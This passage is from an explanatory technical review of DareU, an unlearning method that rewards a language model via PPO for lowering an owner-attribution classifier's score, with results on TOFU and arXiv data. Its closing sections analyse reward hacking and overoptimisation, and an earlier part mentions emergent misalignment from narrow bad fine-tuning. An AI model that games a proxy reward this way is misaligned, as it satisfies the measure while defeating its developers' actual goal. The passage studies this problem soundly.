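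In their tests, accuracy also fell as the number of providers grew. On scientific papers with Llama2, where each field counted as a provider, WASA was right 77% of the time with 10 fields and 63% with 50. The accuracy of BM25, the word-matching formula, fell from 60% to 27%. When WASA was wrong on these papers, it usually assigned the text to another field, probably because the text had features of both. Lu and colleagues report no accuracy for their arXiv classifier, which has to distinguish 20 categories.

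WASA also requires the developer to mark all the data before training, so it doesn't work on a model that has already been trained.

### Guessing membership without looking at the model

High accuracy can be misleading if the texts give away the label. This has been a serious problem in research on membership inference, the task of telling from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a text. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built tests that never use the model. On eight published datasets, these tests did better than the best reported methods that use the model.

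The clearest case is WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia pages about events. The pages that count as training data date from before 2017, and the others from after the start of 2023. With false alarms on 5% of the newer pages, the best published method identified 43.2% of the training pages. Checking only the latest date mentioned in a text identified 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%.

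Newer datasets with smaller gaps in time had the same weakness. One used arXiv papers from February 2023 as training data and papers from March 2023 as non-training data. The term "GPT-4" was about 25 times more common in the March papers, because OpenAI released the model that month. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a blind test that looked for a few telling words identified 2.7% of the training papers, slightly more than the 2.5% identified by the best published method.

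Das and colleagues trained their word-based tests on part of each dataset and evaluated them on the rest, so the tests couldn't have succeeded by memorising the texts. A blind test would be just as accurate for a language model that had never seen any of the texts. An owner classifier has the same limitation. Owners' texts usually differ in topic and style, so a classifier can tell them apart without any information about what the language model learned.

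TOFU has a related problem. Lu and colleagues ran a membership test on the retrained model, which had never trained on the forget set. The test still separated the forget set from held-out text almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. They think this is probably because the forget texts and the held-out texts differ. The test uses the model's probabilities, but its result evidently depended mostly on the texts.

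### Influence that leaves no trace in the text

The opposite error is to miss influence because the output looks nothing like the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an extreme case called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher language model to love a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes developed the same preference.

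In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by fine-tuning the student on 10,000 examples whose outputs contained only three-digit numbers and separators. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rank-32 LoRA adapters, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The numbers clearly influenced the answers, but nothing in a list of numbers would lead a text classifier to associate it with the word "wolf".

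The effect is fragile. It was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the prompt. Without the instruction that had preceded the numbers in training, the same student's share of answers with wolves was 12.9%. A Llama 3.1 model showed no effect.

Lu and colleagues also fine-tune their main models with LoRA at rank 8, the rank at which Nief and colleagues found the strongest effect for cats. But there is no sign that the TOFU data carry a hidden preference, so the cat experiment mainly shows that training data can strongly influence a model's output without resembling it. Emergent misalignment may matter more in practice. Kowal and colleagues describe earlier findings that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it behave badly on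 unrelated questions. Insecure code could therefore help cause a harmful answer about revenge, even though the two texts don't look alike.

### Training a proxy on measured influence

A proxy can also be trained on the effects of training runs instead of owner labels. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples, fine-tuned a 500-million-weight language model on each, and measured every model's loss on separate test texts. They used these losses to train AirRep, a text encoder with 30 million weights.

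The encoder turns each text into a vector e. For a test text x and a set S of training texts z_k, the predicted influence is

f(x, S) = e(x)ᵀ Σ a_k e(z_k), with a_k proportional to exp(|e(x)ᵀ e(z_k)|).

The weights a_k sum to one and emphasise the training texts with the strongest positive or negative link to x. If training on S₁ gave a clearly lower loss on x than training on S₂, the encoder's loss for that pair is

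−w · log σ(f(x, S₁) − f(x, S₂)),

where σ turns the difference into a probability and w is larger when the measured gap is larger. Pairs with a very small gap are left out because it could be noise.

Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on four datasets not used in its training. Its average linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results of retraining, was 0.26. LoGra, an influence-function method that compresses the gradients, scored 0.18, and AirRep's encoder scored 0.08 before this training. Once trained, AirRep was also about 80 times faster than LoGra. Without the weights a_k, AirRep scored 0.20, so some of the improvement came from how it combines the texts in a group.

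They also ran a test similar to the one Lu and colleagues used. For each test text, they checked whether the training texts that a method ranked highest shared its label. The label was one of 66 tasks for FLAN, one of 12 source datasets for Tulu, and safe or unsafe for SafeRLHF. The table compares label accuracy with the datamodeling score (LDS).

| Method | FLAN accuracy | FLAN LDS | Tulu accuracy | Tulu LDS | SafeRLHF accuracy | SafeRLHF LDS |
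|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder before training | 50.6% | 0.01 | 76.6% | 0.01 | 90.6% | 0.27 |
| LoGra | 85.4% | 0.20 | 86.0% | 0.15 | 83.2% | 0.27 |
| AirRep | 86.4% | 0.21 | 88.2% | 0.15 | 87.2% | 0.46 |

The Tulu results are the most relevant because a source dataset is much like a data owner. The untrained encoder found the right source 77% of the time, but its scores had almost no correlation with the effects of retraining. On SafeRLHF, it had the best label accuracy but a much lower datamodeling score than AirRep. An accuracy of 87.7% on owner labels is therefore weak evidence that a classifier measures influence. The comparison isn't perfect, since random subsets usually contain some data from every source, and a method could miss the differences between them yet still predict the effect of removing a whole source.

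AirRep only partly solves the problem because, like the owner classifier, it takes only texts as input. It predicts how training on certain data would change the loss on a text, so it can't show whether a particular model still depends on that data after unlearning. Its advantage is that its scores have been checked against retraining.

Training AirRep may also take too much compute for a single removal. Sun and colleagues estimate that even a smaller version, trained from scratch, becomes faster than LoGra only after about 475,000 examples. By then both have used 5.6 GPU-hours, far more than retraining on TOFU takes. An encoder that works on new datasets could be trained once and reused for many removals, and AirRep did transfer from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one with seven billion weights. Lu and colleagues didn't test AirRep as a reward.

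### From influence functions to probes

Kowal and colleagues start with an influence function and simplify it until it takes little computation. Their method, Concept Influence, measures the effect of training data on a concept, such as "evil", instead of on one particular answer. A vector v represents the concept as a direction in the model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces for a text. If a(x) is the activation for a test prompt x, the influence of training example z on the concept is

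I(z) = ∇(vᵀa(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights.

The first simplification replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. The next ignores how the weights connect the test prompt and the training example, which leaves only vᵀ and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Kowal and colleagues approximate that gradient by the difference between the activation for the training answer y and the activation for the model's own answer y′. This gives the projection difference,

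vᵀ[a(z, y) − a(z, y′)].

Leaving out the model's own answer gives the vector filter, vᵀa(z, y), which measures only how strongly the training text expresses the concept.

| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked examples from four datasets that cause emergent misalignment and retrained the model. Concept Influence worked best throughout. The two faster methods did well when the training texts were similar to the test questions, as with misaligned opinions. They did much worse on maths problems with deliberate mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the fast methods and the Hessian-based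 ones measure fundamentally different kinds of influence, because the fast ones do not account for what would happen if an example were removed.

Resemblance can still be useful for choosing training data. On a real collection of conversations, the vector filter selected the 5% of examples that seemed safest. A model fine-tuned on these followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data (both scored 67), and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of about 2.3. Here the developer trains a new model and can check the result directly. In unlearning, the developer usually has no retrained model to use to find out that the proxy was wrong.

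The owner classifier approximates influence less directly than these probes do. The vector filter uses the base model's activations, and its derivation shows which parts of the influence function it leaves out. The classifier learns only from owner labels, so its score reflects influence only to the extent that resemblance and influence are correlated in the data.

### The classifier also contains the forget set

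The classifier trains on every owner's texts, including the forget set, so it depends on data that the developer has promised to remove. Lu and colleagues warn that someone with access to the classifier could use it for membership inference, and they advise developers to protect it. They add that a developer can discard it once unlearning is complete, since the main model answers questions without it.

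Discarding the classifier after one data owner withdraws makes later requests harder. If another owner withdraws, the developer has to train a new classifier on the remaining owners' data. That classifier has no class for the owner who left earlier, so it would assign any surviving text from that owner to someone else. Keeping the old classifier avoids this problem but leaves the developer with a model trained on withdrawn data.

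## How does unlearning with an attribution reward work, and what did it achieve?

The attribution classifier scores text, but ordinary training cannot lower that score directly because a language model samples each token from its probabilities. A small change in the weights changes how likely an answer is, but not the answer's score, so no gradient passes from the score back to the weights.

Reinforcement learning instead changes how often the model gives each answer. If s(y) is the reward for answer y and π(y) is its probability, the expected reward is Σ π(y) · s(y), and its gradient is

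∇ Σ π(y) · s(y) = Σ π(y) · s(y) · ∇log π(y).

The right side is an average over answers drawn from the model, so a developer can estimate it by sampling answers and scoring them, without knowing how the scorer works internally. DareU does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models on rewards.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and video games. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. For a language model, the action is the next token and the policy is the model itself.

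Suppose a model answers the question about Edward Patrick Sullivan's book with "Nell" 90% of the time, for a reward of −1, and with an invented title 10% of the time, for a reward of 0. The expected reward is −0.9. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the expected reward, so "Nell" has an advantage of −0.1 and the invented title has an advantage of +0.9. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

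Subtracting the expected reward doesn't change the gradient on average, but it makes an estimate from a few samples much less noisy. This is useful in DareU because its rewards are never positive, so training on the raw rewards could only lower the probability of sampled answers or leave it unchanged, much like gradient ascent on the model's own outputs. After the subtraction, an answer with a higher reward than expected has a positive advantage, and training directly raises its probability when the model samples it.

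PPO applies this to every token. A second learned function V, the value function, predicts the total reward still to come, given the question and the answer so far. If r_t is the reward at token t, T is the number of tokens and c_t is the text before token t, then

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + … up to the last token, and A_t = R_t − V(c_t).

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count less.

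Generating answers is slow, so PPO uses each batch for several updates. After the first update, the answers no longer come from the current model, and PPO corrects for this with the ratio

s_t = π(token t | c_t) / π_old(token t | c_t),

where π_old is the model that wrote the answers. If the new model is half as likely to choose a token, that token counts half as much. The correction becomes unreliable when the two models differ a lot, so PPO limits the incentive to move away from π_old. It maximises the average of

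min(s_t · A_t, clip(s_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t),

where the clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, which DareU also uses, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

For a token with advantage −1, the objective is −1 at s = 1. Lowering the token's probability by a fifth raises the objective to −0.8, and lowering it further does not raise it any more. If an update makes the token 50% more likely, the objective falls to −1.5, because the minimum keeps the full penalty. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clip as approximating a limit on how far the policy may move, without the second-order calculations that an earlier method needed.

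Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without the clipping limit on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε = 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random.

In the main DareU experiments, training passes through the data only once, and according to Lu and colleagues, π_old is then the original model throughout. The original model therefore generates all the answers used for training, and the clip is based on how far each token's probability has moved from its original value. If a token starts with a probability of 0.99, the objective stops giving an incentive to lower it further at about 0.79, where the token would still be the most likely choice. Probabilities can still move well past the threshold, because all tokens share the same weights and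 an update for one token can affect another. A change in one uncertain word can also change the rest of the answer.

### From attribution scores to rewards

DareU divides an answer into segments of κ tokens. The classifier scores the text from the start of the answer to the end of each segment, and every token in that segment gets that score. The main TOFU experiments use 15 segments per answer. The score is always for the question's owner alone, even when several owners have withdrawn.

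DareU then converts each score b with the function

χ(b) = clip(ln(1 − b)/1.05, −1, 0).

(It first keeps b slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the logarithm stays finite.) The function gives these values:

| Attribution score | Transformed score |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.30 | −0.34 |
| 0.50 | −0.66 |
| 0.65 | −1.00 |
| 0.70 | −1.00 |
| 0.99 | −1.00 |

The penalty rises at an increasing rate up to a score of about 0.65 and is constant above it. Lu and colleagues chose this shape to suppress strongly attributed answers quickly while treating weakly attributed ones gently, which they expect to protect the retain set. But scores of 0.7 and 0.99 receive the same penalty. The original model's forget answers have an average score of 0.738, so many of them probably start above 0.65, where slightly lowering the score doesn't change the penalty. If every prefix of every sampled answer scored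 above 0.65, an accurate value function would predict the same penalty for all of them, and the attribution reward would provide no training signal. The model has to learn from the samples and prefixes that happen to score lower.

The reward for a token is the average of the transformed scores up to that point, minus a penalty for drifting away from π_old:

r_t = mean of χ over tokens 1 to t − λ · KL(π ‖ π_old), with λ = 0.1.

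KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. Here it compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. Since π_old is the original model in the main experiments, this term weakly pulls the model being trained towards the behaviour that unlearning is supposed to remove.

Suppose an answer has 12 tokens in three segments, with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The transformed scores are −0.21, −0.66 and −1. Without the drift penalty, the rewards at the ends of the segments are the running averages of the transformed scores, which are −0.21, −0.44 and −0.62. Averaging smooths out jumps between segments and carries early scores forward into every later reward.

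As a result, the beginning of an answer counts far more than the end. In a 60-token answer with 15 segments, the score of the first four tokens has about 85 times as much weight in the undiscounted reward as the score of the complete answer, and discounting makes the difference larger. This seems a poor fit for answers like the one about Sullivan, which repeats most of the question before giving the title of the book. Even so, scoring the answer in stages worked much better in the experiments than scoring it only at the end.

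### Protecting the retain set

So far, nothing in the objective concerns the retain set. DareU adds a distillation term, which keeps the model's next-token probabilities on retain questions close to those of the original model π_N:

L_dis = average of KL(π_N ‖ π) over the tokens of answers to retain questions.

The complete objective is to maximise

J(θ) − λ_dis · L_dis(θ),

where J is the PPO objective on the forget set and λ_dis is 2 in the main TOFU experiments. Training then goes as follows:

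1. Train the classifier on all the owners' answers and freeze it.
2. Draw a batch of forget questions and a batch of retain questions.
3. Sample an answer to each forget question from π_old at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely tokens slightly more than the model's own probabilities do.
4. Score the growing prefixes, then calculate the rewards and advantages.
5. Update the model on this batch, 20 times on TOFU, alternating between the forget objective and the distillation term.
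6. Go back to step 2 until the forget questions run out.

The distillation term trains the model to imitate the original model, but unlearning is judged against the retrained model. If the forget set also influenced the original model's answers to retain questions, the term would preserve that influence. This probably matters little on TOFU, where the original and retrained models have almost the same recall on the retain set.

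Other researchers have used reinforcement learning for unlearning with different rewards. *RULE* rewards a model for refusing questions related to the forget set. Lu and colleagues object that such refusals reveal which owners have withdrawn. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, criticise unlearning methods that depend on costly external reward models. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares several answers to the same question instead of using a value function. Lu and colleagues rejected it because generating several answers takes more computation. They didn't test RULE or Zaradoukas and colleagues' method in their experiments, so it isn't clear how much of DareU's performance comes from the attribution reward and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

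### Results on TOFU

The experiments used Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B, with three random seeds for each result. Lu and colleagues compared DareU with retraining and seven other methods, and they tried four learning rates for each of these. Besides gradient ascent, gradient difference, SCRUB and NPO, the comparison included:

- fine-tuning, which simply continues training on the retain set,
- SCRN, a variant of Newton's method, and
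- IDK, which trains the model to answer forget questions with "I don't know".

The table shows ROUGE-L recall and the Tug-of-War score for Llama2 on TOFU.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Test set | Tug-of-War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.812 | 0.455 |
| Retraining | 0.381 | 0.917 | 0.818 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.772 | 0.887 | 0.775 | 0.563 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
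| Gradient difference | 0.419 | 0.601 | 0.760 | 0.614 |
| SCRUB | 0.268 | 0.302 | 0.283 | 0.219 |
| SCRN | 0.292 | 0.270 | 0.657 | 0.251 |
| IDK | 0.028 | 0.804 | 0.795 | 0.548 |
| NPO | 0.286 | 0.318 | 0.473 | 0.239 |
| DareU | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.816 |

DareU came closest to the retrained model on the forget set, and its lead over the next best method in the Tug-of-War score is far larger than the variation between runs. Gradient difference did almost as well on the forget set, with 0.419, but lost much more on the retain set. DareU also substantially hurt performance on the retain set, where its recall of 0.797 is 0.120 below the retrained model's. This is by far the largest of its three gaps from the retrained model.

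The comparison changes two things at once, since DareU has both a new objective for the forget set and a distillation term for the retain set. Nobody tested gradient ascent or NPO with the distillation term, or DareU without it, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. SCRUB offers some evidence that a term of this kind isn't enough. It also trains the model to stay close to the original on the retain set, yet its retain recall was only 0.302 and varied widely between runs.

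Recall may also make the removal look more complete than it is. TOFU also measures the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities a model gives to correct and incorrect answers. It was 0.508 for the original model, 0.669 for the retrained model and 0.564 for DareU, so DareU moved about a third of the way from the original to the retrained model. Closeness to the retrained model is a more sensible standard than the higher ratio Lu and colleagues treat as better, because the model ruined by gradient ascent reached 0.739.

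### Results on the arXiv abstracts and with Qwen3

DareU had the highest Tug-of-War score with both models and both datasets, but it unlearned much less of the arXiv abstracts than of TOFU. In the table, "gap closed" is the drop in forget recall as a share of the drop that retraining achieves.

| Setting | Forget recall: original | Forget recall: DareU | Forget recall: retraining | Gap closed | Retain recall: DareU | Retain recall: retraining |
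|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, TOFU | 0.908 | 0.407 | 0.381 | 95% | 0.797 | 0.917 |
| Qwen3, TOFU | 0.848 | 0.465 | 0.375 | 81% | 0.718 | 0.827 |
| Llama2, arXiv | 0.825 | 0.456 | 0.172 | 57% | 0.704 | 0.908 |
| Qwen3, arXiv | 0.779 | 0.405 | 0.170 | 61% | 0.659 | 0.846 |

On the arXiv abstracts, Llama2 still recovered 0.456 of the text it was supposed to forget, compared with 0.172 after retraining. It also lost about a fifth of its recall on the abstracts it was supposed to keep. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and SCRN all came closer to the retrained model on the forget set, but their recall on the retain set was between 0.191 and 0.442.

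Lu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the longer texts and the larger dataset. The training settings may also have contributed, since for Llama2 on the abstracts they used 6 updates per batch instead of 20, smaller batches, and a slightly higher learning rate.

The results are more favourable on extraction strength, which is high when the model needs only a short opening to reproduce the rest of a text. For Llama2 on the forget abstracts, it fell from 0.101 to 0.013, compared with 0.000 for the retrained model. For Qwen3, it fell from 0.071 to 0.025. Comparisons with other methods on this metric are unreliable because the published values for gradient ascent, gradient difference, SCRUB and NPO are identical for Llama2 and Qwen3, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

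The published Tug-of-War scores for DareU and the runner-up were as follows.

| Setting | DareU | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2, TOFU | 0.816 | 0.614 (gradient difference) |
| Qwen3, TOFU | 0.797 | 0.731 (SCRUB) |
| Llama2, arXiv | 0.622 | 0.532 (gradient difference) |
| Qwen3, arXiv | 0.660 | 0.558 (gradient difference) |

Several of these scores don't follow from the published recall values. For Llama2 on the abstracts, the formula gives

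(1 − 0.284)(1 − 0.204) ≈ 0.570

for DareU instead of 0.622. Recalculating every score from the average recalls still puts DareU first in all four settings. Its lead grows slightly on TOFU with Llama2 but shrinks in the other three. On TOFU with Qwen3, for example, it falls to about 0.05, and IDK becomes the runner-up.

### How much do the details matter?

The table shows what happened when Lu and colleagues changed one setting at a time for Llama2 on TOFU.

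| Change | Forget recall | Retain recall | Tug-of-War |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main settings) | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.816 |
| One score for the complete answer | 0.631 | 0.813 | 0.655 |
| 10 scores per answer | 0.427 | 0.803 | 0.810 |
| 20 scores per answer | 0.390 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| One score for every token | 0.427 | 0.804 | 0.822 |
| 15 updates per batch | 0.468 | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| 25 updates per batch | 0.392 | 0.786 | 0.832 |
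| Learning rate 0.0001 instead of 0.00015 | 0.470 | 0.822 | 0.792 |
| Learning rate 0.0002 | 0.366 | 0.761 | 0.781 |
| Distillation strength 1 instead of 2 | 0.385 | 0.767 | 0.805 |
| Distillation strength 3 | 0.441 | 0.814 | 0.794 |

Scoring the answer only once was the one change that did serious harm. A single score gives the model little information about which part of the answer led to it. Going from 10 to 20 scores seemed to improve removal, but scoring every token was no better than scoring 10 times, so scoring very often has no clear benefit. DareU beat gradient difference's 0.614 with every setting in the table, so its lead on TOFU is unlikely to depend on lucky tuning.

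Forget recall, however, ranged from 0.366 to 0.470 depending on the learning rate alone. The main run also stopped well short of its target, with an average attribution score of 0.324 rather than the intended zero. How much the model forgets therefore depends partly on how long the developer trains it and at what learning rate. In these experiments, a retrained model showed that 0.407 was close to the right value. A developer without one would have no such guide for deciding when to stop, which is also a problem with gradient ascent. But training somewhat too much or too little does much less damage with DareU than with gradient ascent.

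### Three attribution functions as rewards

Lu and colleagues also tried replacing the reward model with either the classifier based on the sentence encoder DeBERTaV3 or WASA, the watermarking method by Wang and colleagues. With WASA, the score is the probability of the withdrawn owner's watermark.

| Reward | Accuracy on owner labels | Forget recall | Retain recall | Tug-of-War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
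| Language-model classifier | 87.7% | 0.407 | 0.797 | 0.816 |
| DeBERTaV3 classifier | 87.8% | 0.426 | 0.798 | 0.800 |
| WASA | 79.4% | 0.427 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

With three runs per reward, the differences between the Tug-of-War scores are too small to rank the rewards. Lu and colleagues take the similar results as support for de-attribution as an objective. The results do show that DareU doesn't depend on one particular classifier. But they are weak evidence about influence, because all three rewards largely measure which owner's data a text resembles, and the watermarks WASA's model generates depend partly on the kind of text.

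Another possible explanation is that the rest of the method determines most of the result. WASA was about eight percentage points less accurate but did equally well, and changing the learning rate or the number of updates affected forget recall more than changing the reward did. A useful control would be a reward unrelated to the owners, with the same number of updates and distillation term.

### Larger, smaller and repeated removals

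DareU's Tug-of-War score fell only slightly as the share of TOFU to be removed grew, from 0.826 with 200 forget examples to 0.816 with 400 and 0.812 with 800.

Data owners may withdraw one after another, and small errors from each removal could build up. To test this, Lu and colleagues split the 400 forget examples into five rounds of 80 and ran DareU once per round. In their plot, forget recall stayed close to that of retraining throughout, and retain recall stayed reasonably high. This is encouraging for a handful of requests, but a service with many data owners could receive far more than five.

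Most of the experiments train only LoRA adapters, but in one run Lu and colleagues updated all of Llama2's weights during both fine-tuning and unlearning. Forget recall fell from 0.932 to 0.288, slightly below the retrained model's 0.341. Retain recall was 0.793 and test recall was 0.778, compared with 0.994 and 0.972 for the retrained model. The published Tug-of-War score is 0.752, but the formula gives about 0.61. Leaving out the test set gives 0.76, so the published score probably omits it. By the full formula, DareU did noticeably worse here than with adapters, although this was a single run and may not be typical.

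### What it costs

DareU is slower than most of the methods it outperformed. On TOFU with Llama2, it took 471 seconds, compared with 31 for gradient ascent and 55 for gradient difference. It takes longer than gradient ascent because it has to generate each answer one token at a time, while gradient ascent can process all the tokens of a known answer at once. For a developer who wants a usable model, though, the relevant comparison is with retraining.

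| Setting | Time: DareU | Time: retraining | Peak memory: DareU | Peak memory: retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, TOFU | 471 s | 1,224 s | 69 GB | 55 GB |
| Qwen3, TOFU | 521 s | 1,500 s | 98 GB | 75 GB |
| Llama2, arXiv | 1,595 s | 7,853 s | 123 GB | 55 GB |
| Qwen3, arXiv | 1,851 s | 9,657 s | 133 GB | 75 GB |

DareU took 35% to 39% as long as retraining on TOFU, and about 20% as long on the arXiv abstracts. It needed more memory than retraining in every case, and more than twice as much with Llama2 on the abstracts.

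Lu and colleagues do not state whether these times include training the classifier. As a rough estimate, if training time is proportional to the number of weights and examples, training the classifier for Llama2 on TOFU would take about three and a half minutes, bringing the total to roughly 56% of the time of retraining. For a dataset as small as TOFU, the saving amounts to minutes either way. It should be larger when the retain set is large and the forget set is small, because retraining has to go through the whole retain set several times. Faster software for generating text would also increase the saving.

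### The limits that Lu and colleagues state

Besides the computing time, Lu and colleagues name the quality of the attribution function as a limit and expect a better function to improve the results. They also point out that the developer needs the fine-tuning or pretraining data to train a classifier. Many people who use a published model therefore can't apply DareU, because they never had the model's pretraining data.

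In principle, a developer with access to the pretraining data, or a sample of it, could use DareU to make a model unlearn some of it. Lu and colleagues didn't test this because retraining a model from scratch for comparison would cost too much. They offer the run that updated all of Llama2's weights as a proof of concept, but that run still used fine-tuning data. Pretraining datasets are far larger, and much of their data has no labelled owner.

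In a summary for a general audience, Lu and colleagues describe the aim as making a model's answers "untraceable" to the removed data. In the paper, they warn that de-attribution may not certify that a developer has removed the data or complied with a legal request, and they advise developers to check the removal by other methods.

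## What goes wrong when the classifier's score is optimised directly?

DareU uses the classifier's score as a proxy for influence. This is reasonable for the original model's answers on TOFU, but training changes those answers. A score can fall because the model no longer depends on the forget set, or because a change in wording causes the classifier to make an error, and the reward is the same in both cases. Researchers call it reward hacking when optimising an imperfect proxy makes the real result worse.

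### How a proxy parts from its goal

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and let J̃(π) be its expected proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J̃(π′) > J̃(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, and the proxy is unhackable.

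For the question about Sullivan's book, the attribution scores are 0.9998 for the original model's answer, 0.006 for the retrained model's and 0.282 for gibberish. If the proxy reward is one minus the score, and the true reward is 1 for the retrained model's answer and 0 for the other two, then gibberish gets a proxy reward of 0.718 despite a true reward of 0.

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
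|---|---|---|
| Original answer half the time, retrained answer half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always gibberish | 0.72 | 0 |

The classifier correctly ranks the retrained model's answer first. But switching from the mixed policy to one that outputs only gibberish raises the classifier's score and eliminates the true reward.

The problem is general because an expected reward is a weighted average, so it changes linearly with the probabilities of the answers and rises fastest in one fixed direction. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies, which may give any answer any probability, only if one of the rewards is constant or the two rank every policy identically.

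The prospects are better if the choice is limited to a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues. Under the corrected version, every finite set of policies that meets a mild condition has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This shows only that such a proxy exists, so a particular classifier may not be one.

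The theorems don't imply that training will find a harmful change, and they don't quite describe unlearning, where the goal is to match the retrained model, not to maximise expected reward. The retrained model spreads its probability over many answers, but a policy that always repeats one low-scoring answer can earn just as much reward. So even a classifier that ranked every answer correctly wouldn't determine the right distribution.

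*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and optimising it must produce a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. If the original model is the base policy and the Tug-of-War score is the true reward, DareU's result is not reward hacking under the 2024 definition, since DareU raised the score from 0.455 to 0.816. This shows only that DareU did better than leaving the model unchanged.

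### The rise and fall of the true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured how a proxy and its goal diverge as training proceeds. They used a fixed "gold" reward model, in place of human judges, to label the data for training proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against these proxies while tracking the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the current model and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

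R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data used to train it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d* = e^(α/β − 1). The score is back to its starting value at e · d*. In terms of KL divergence, the whole gain has disappeared at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Larger language models scored better overall, but they reached the peak at about the same distance and had a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

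The decline can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, reports it for methods that train a language model directly on preference data. The same formula fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length, a simple feature that such methods exploit, didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

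A better classifier might delay the peak, but nobody can yet calculate by how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect.

DareU's results suggest a similar curve. Lu and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch in one experiment and the number of passes through the data in another. The table lists the results of both experiments for Llama2 on TOFU, ordered by total updates.

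| Updates per batch | Passes | Forget recall | Tug-of-War |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 0.908 | 0.455 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.468 | 0.791 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.407 | 0.816 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.392 | 0.832 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.323 | 0.793 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.274 | 0.749 |

The target for forget recall is 0.381, the retrained model's value. The unlearned model's forget recall drops below this during the second pass and keeps falling. Retain recall only falls from 0.797 to 0.784 over the extra passes, so most of the later decline in the Tug-of-War score comes from over-forgetting on the forget set.

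The two experiments aren't perfectly comparable, because each new pass samples fresh answers and replaces the old policy that limits the updates. The small differences near the peak are also within the variation between runs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of over-forgetting and attribute it to the classifier, which may still give a high score to an answer the model has already unlearned, so that training keeps changing the answer unnecessarily.

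### Does the objective avoid gibberish?

Lu and colleagues argue that lowering the attribution score, unlike lowering the likelihood, doesn't always favour a model that has collapsed into gibberish. The Sullivan question supports this, since the gibberish has a higher score than the retrained model's answer. But on average over the whole forget set, the gibberish has the lower score.

| Model | Average attribution score | Forget recall | Gibberish answers |
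|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.738 | 0.908 | 0% |
| SCRN | 0.743 | 0.292 | 10.75% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 0.549 | 0.419 | 0% |
| IDK | 0.394 | 0.028 | 0% |
| SCRUB | 0.335 | 0.268 | 45.25% |
| DareU | 0.324 | 0.407 | 4.08% |
| NPO | 0.164 | 0.286 | 23.58% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.013 | 0.000 | 100% |
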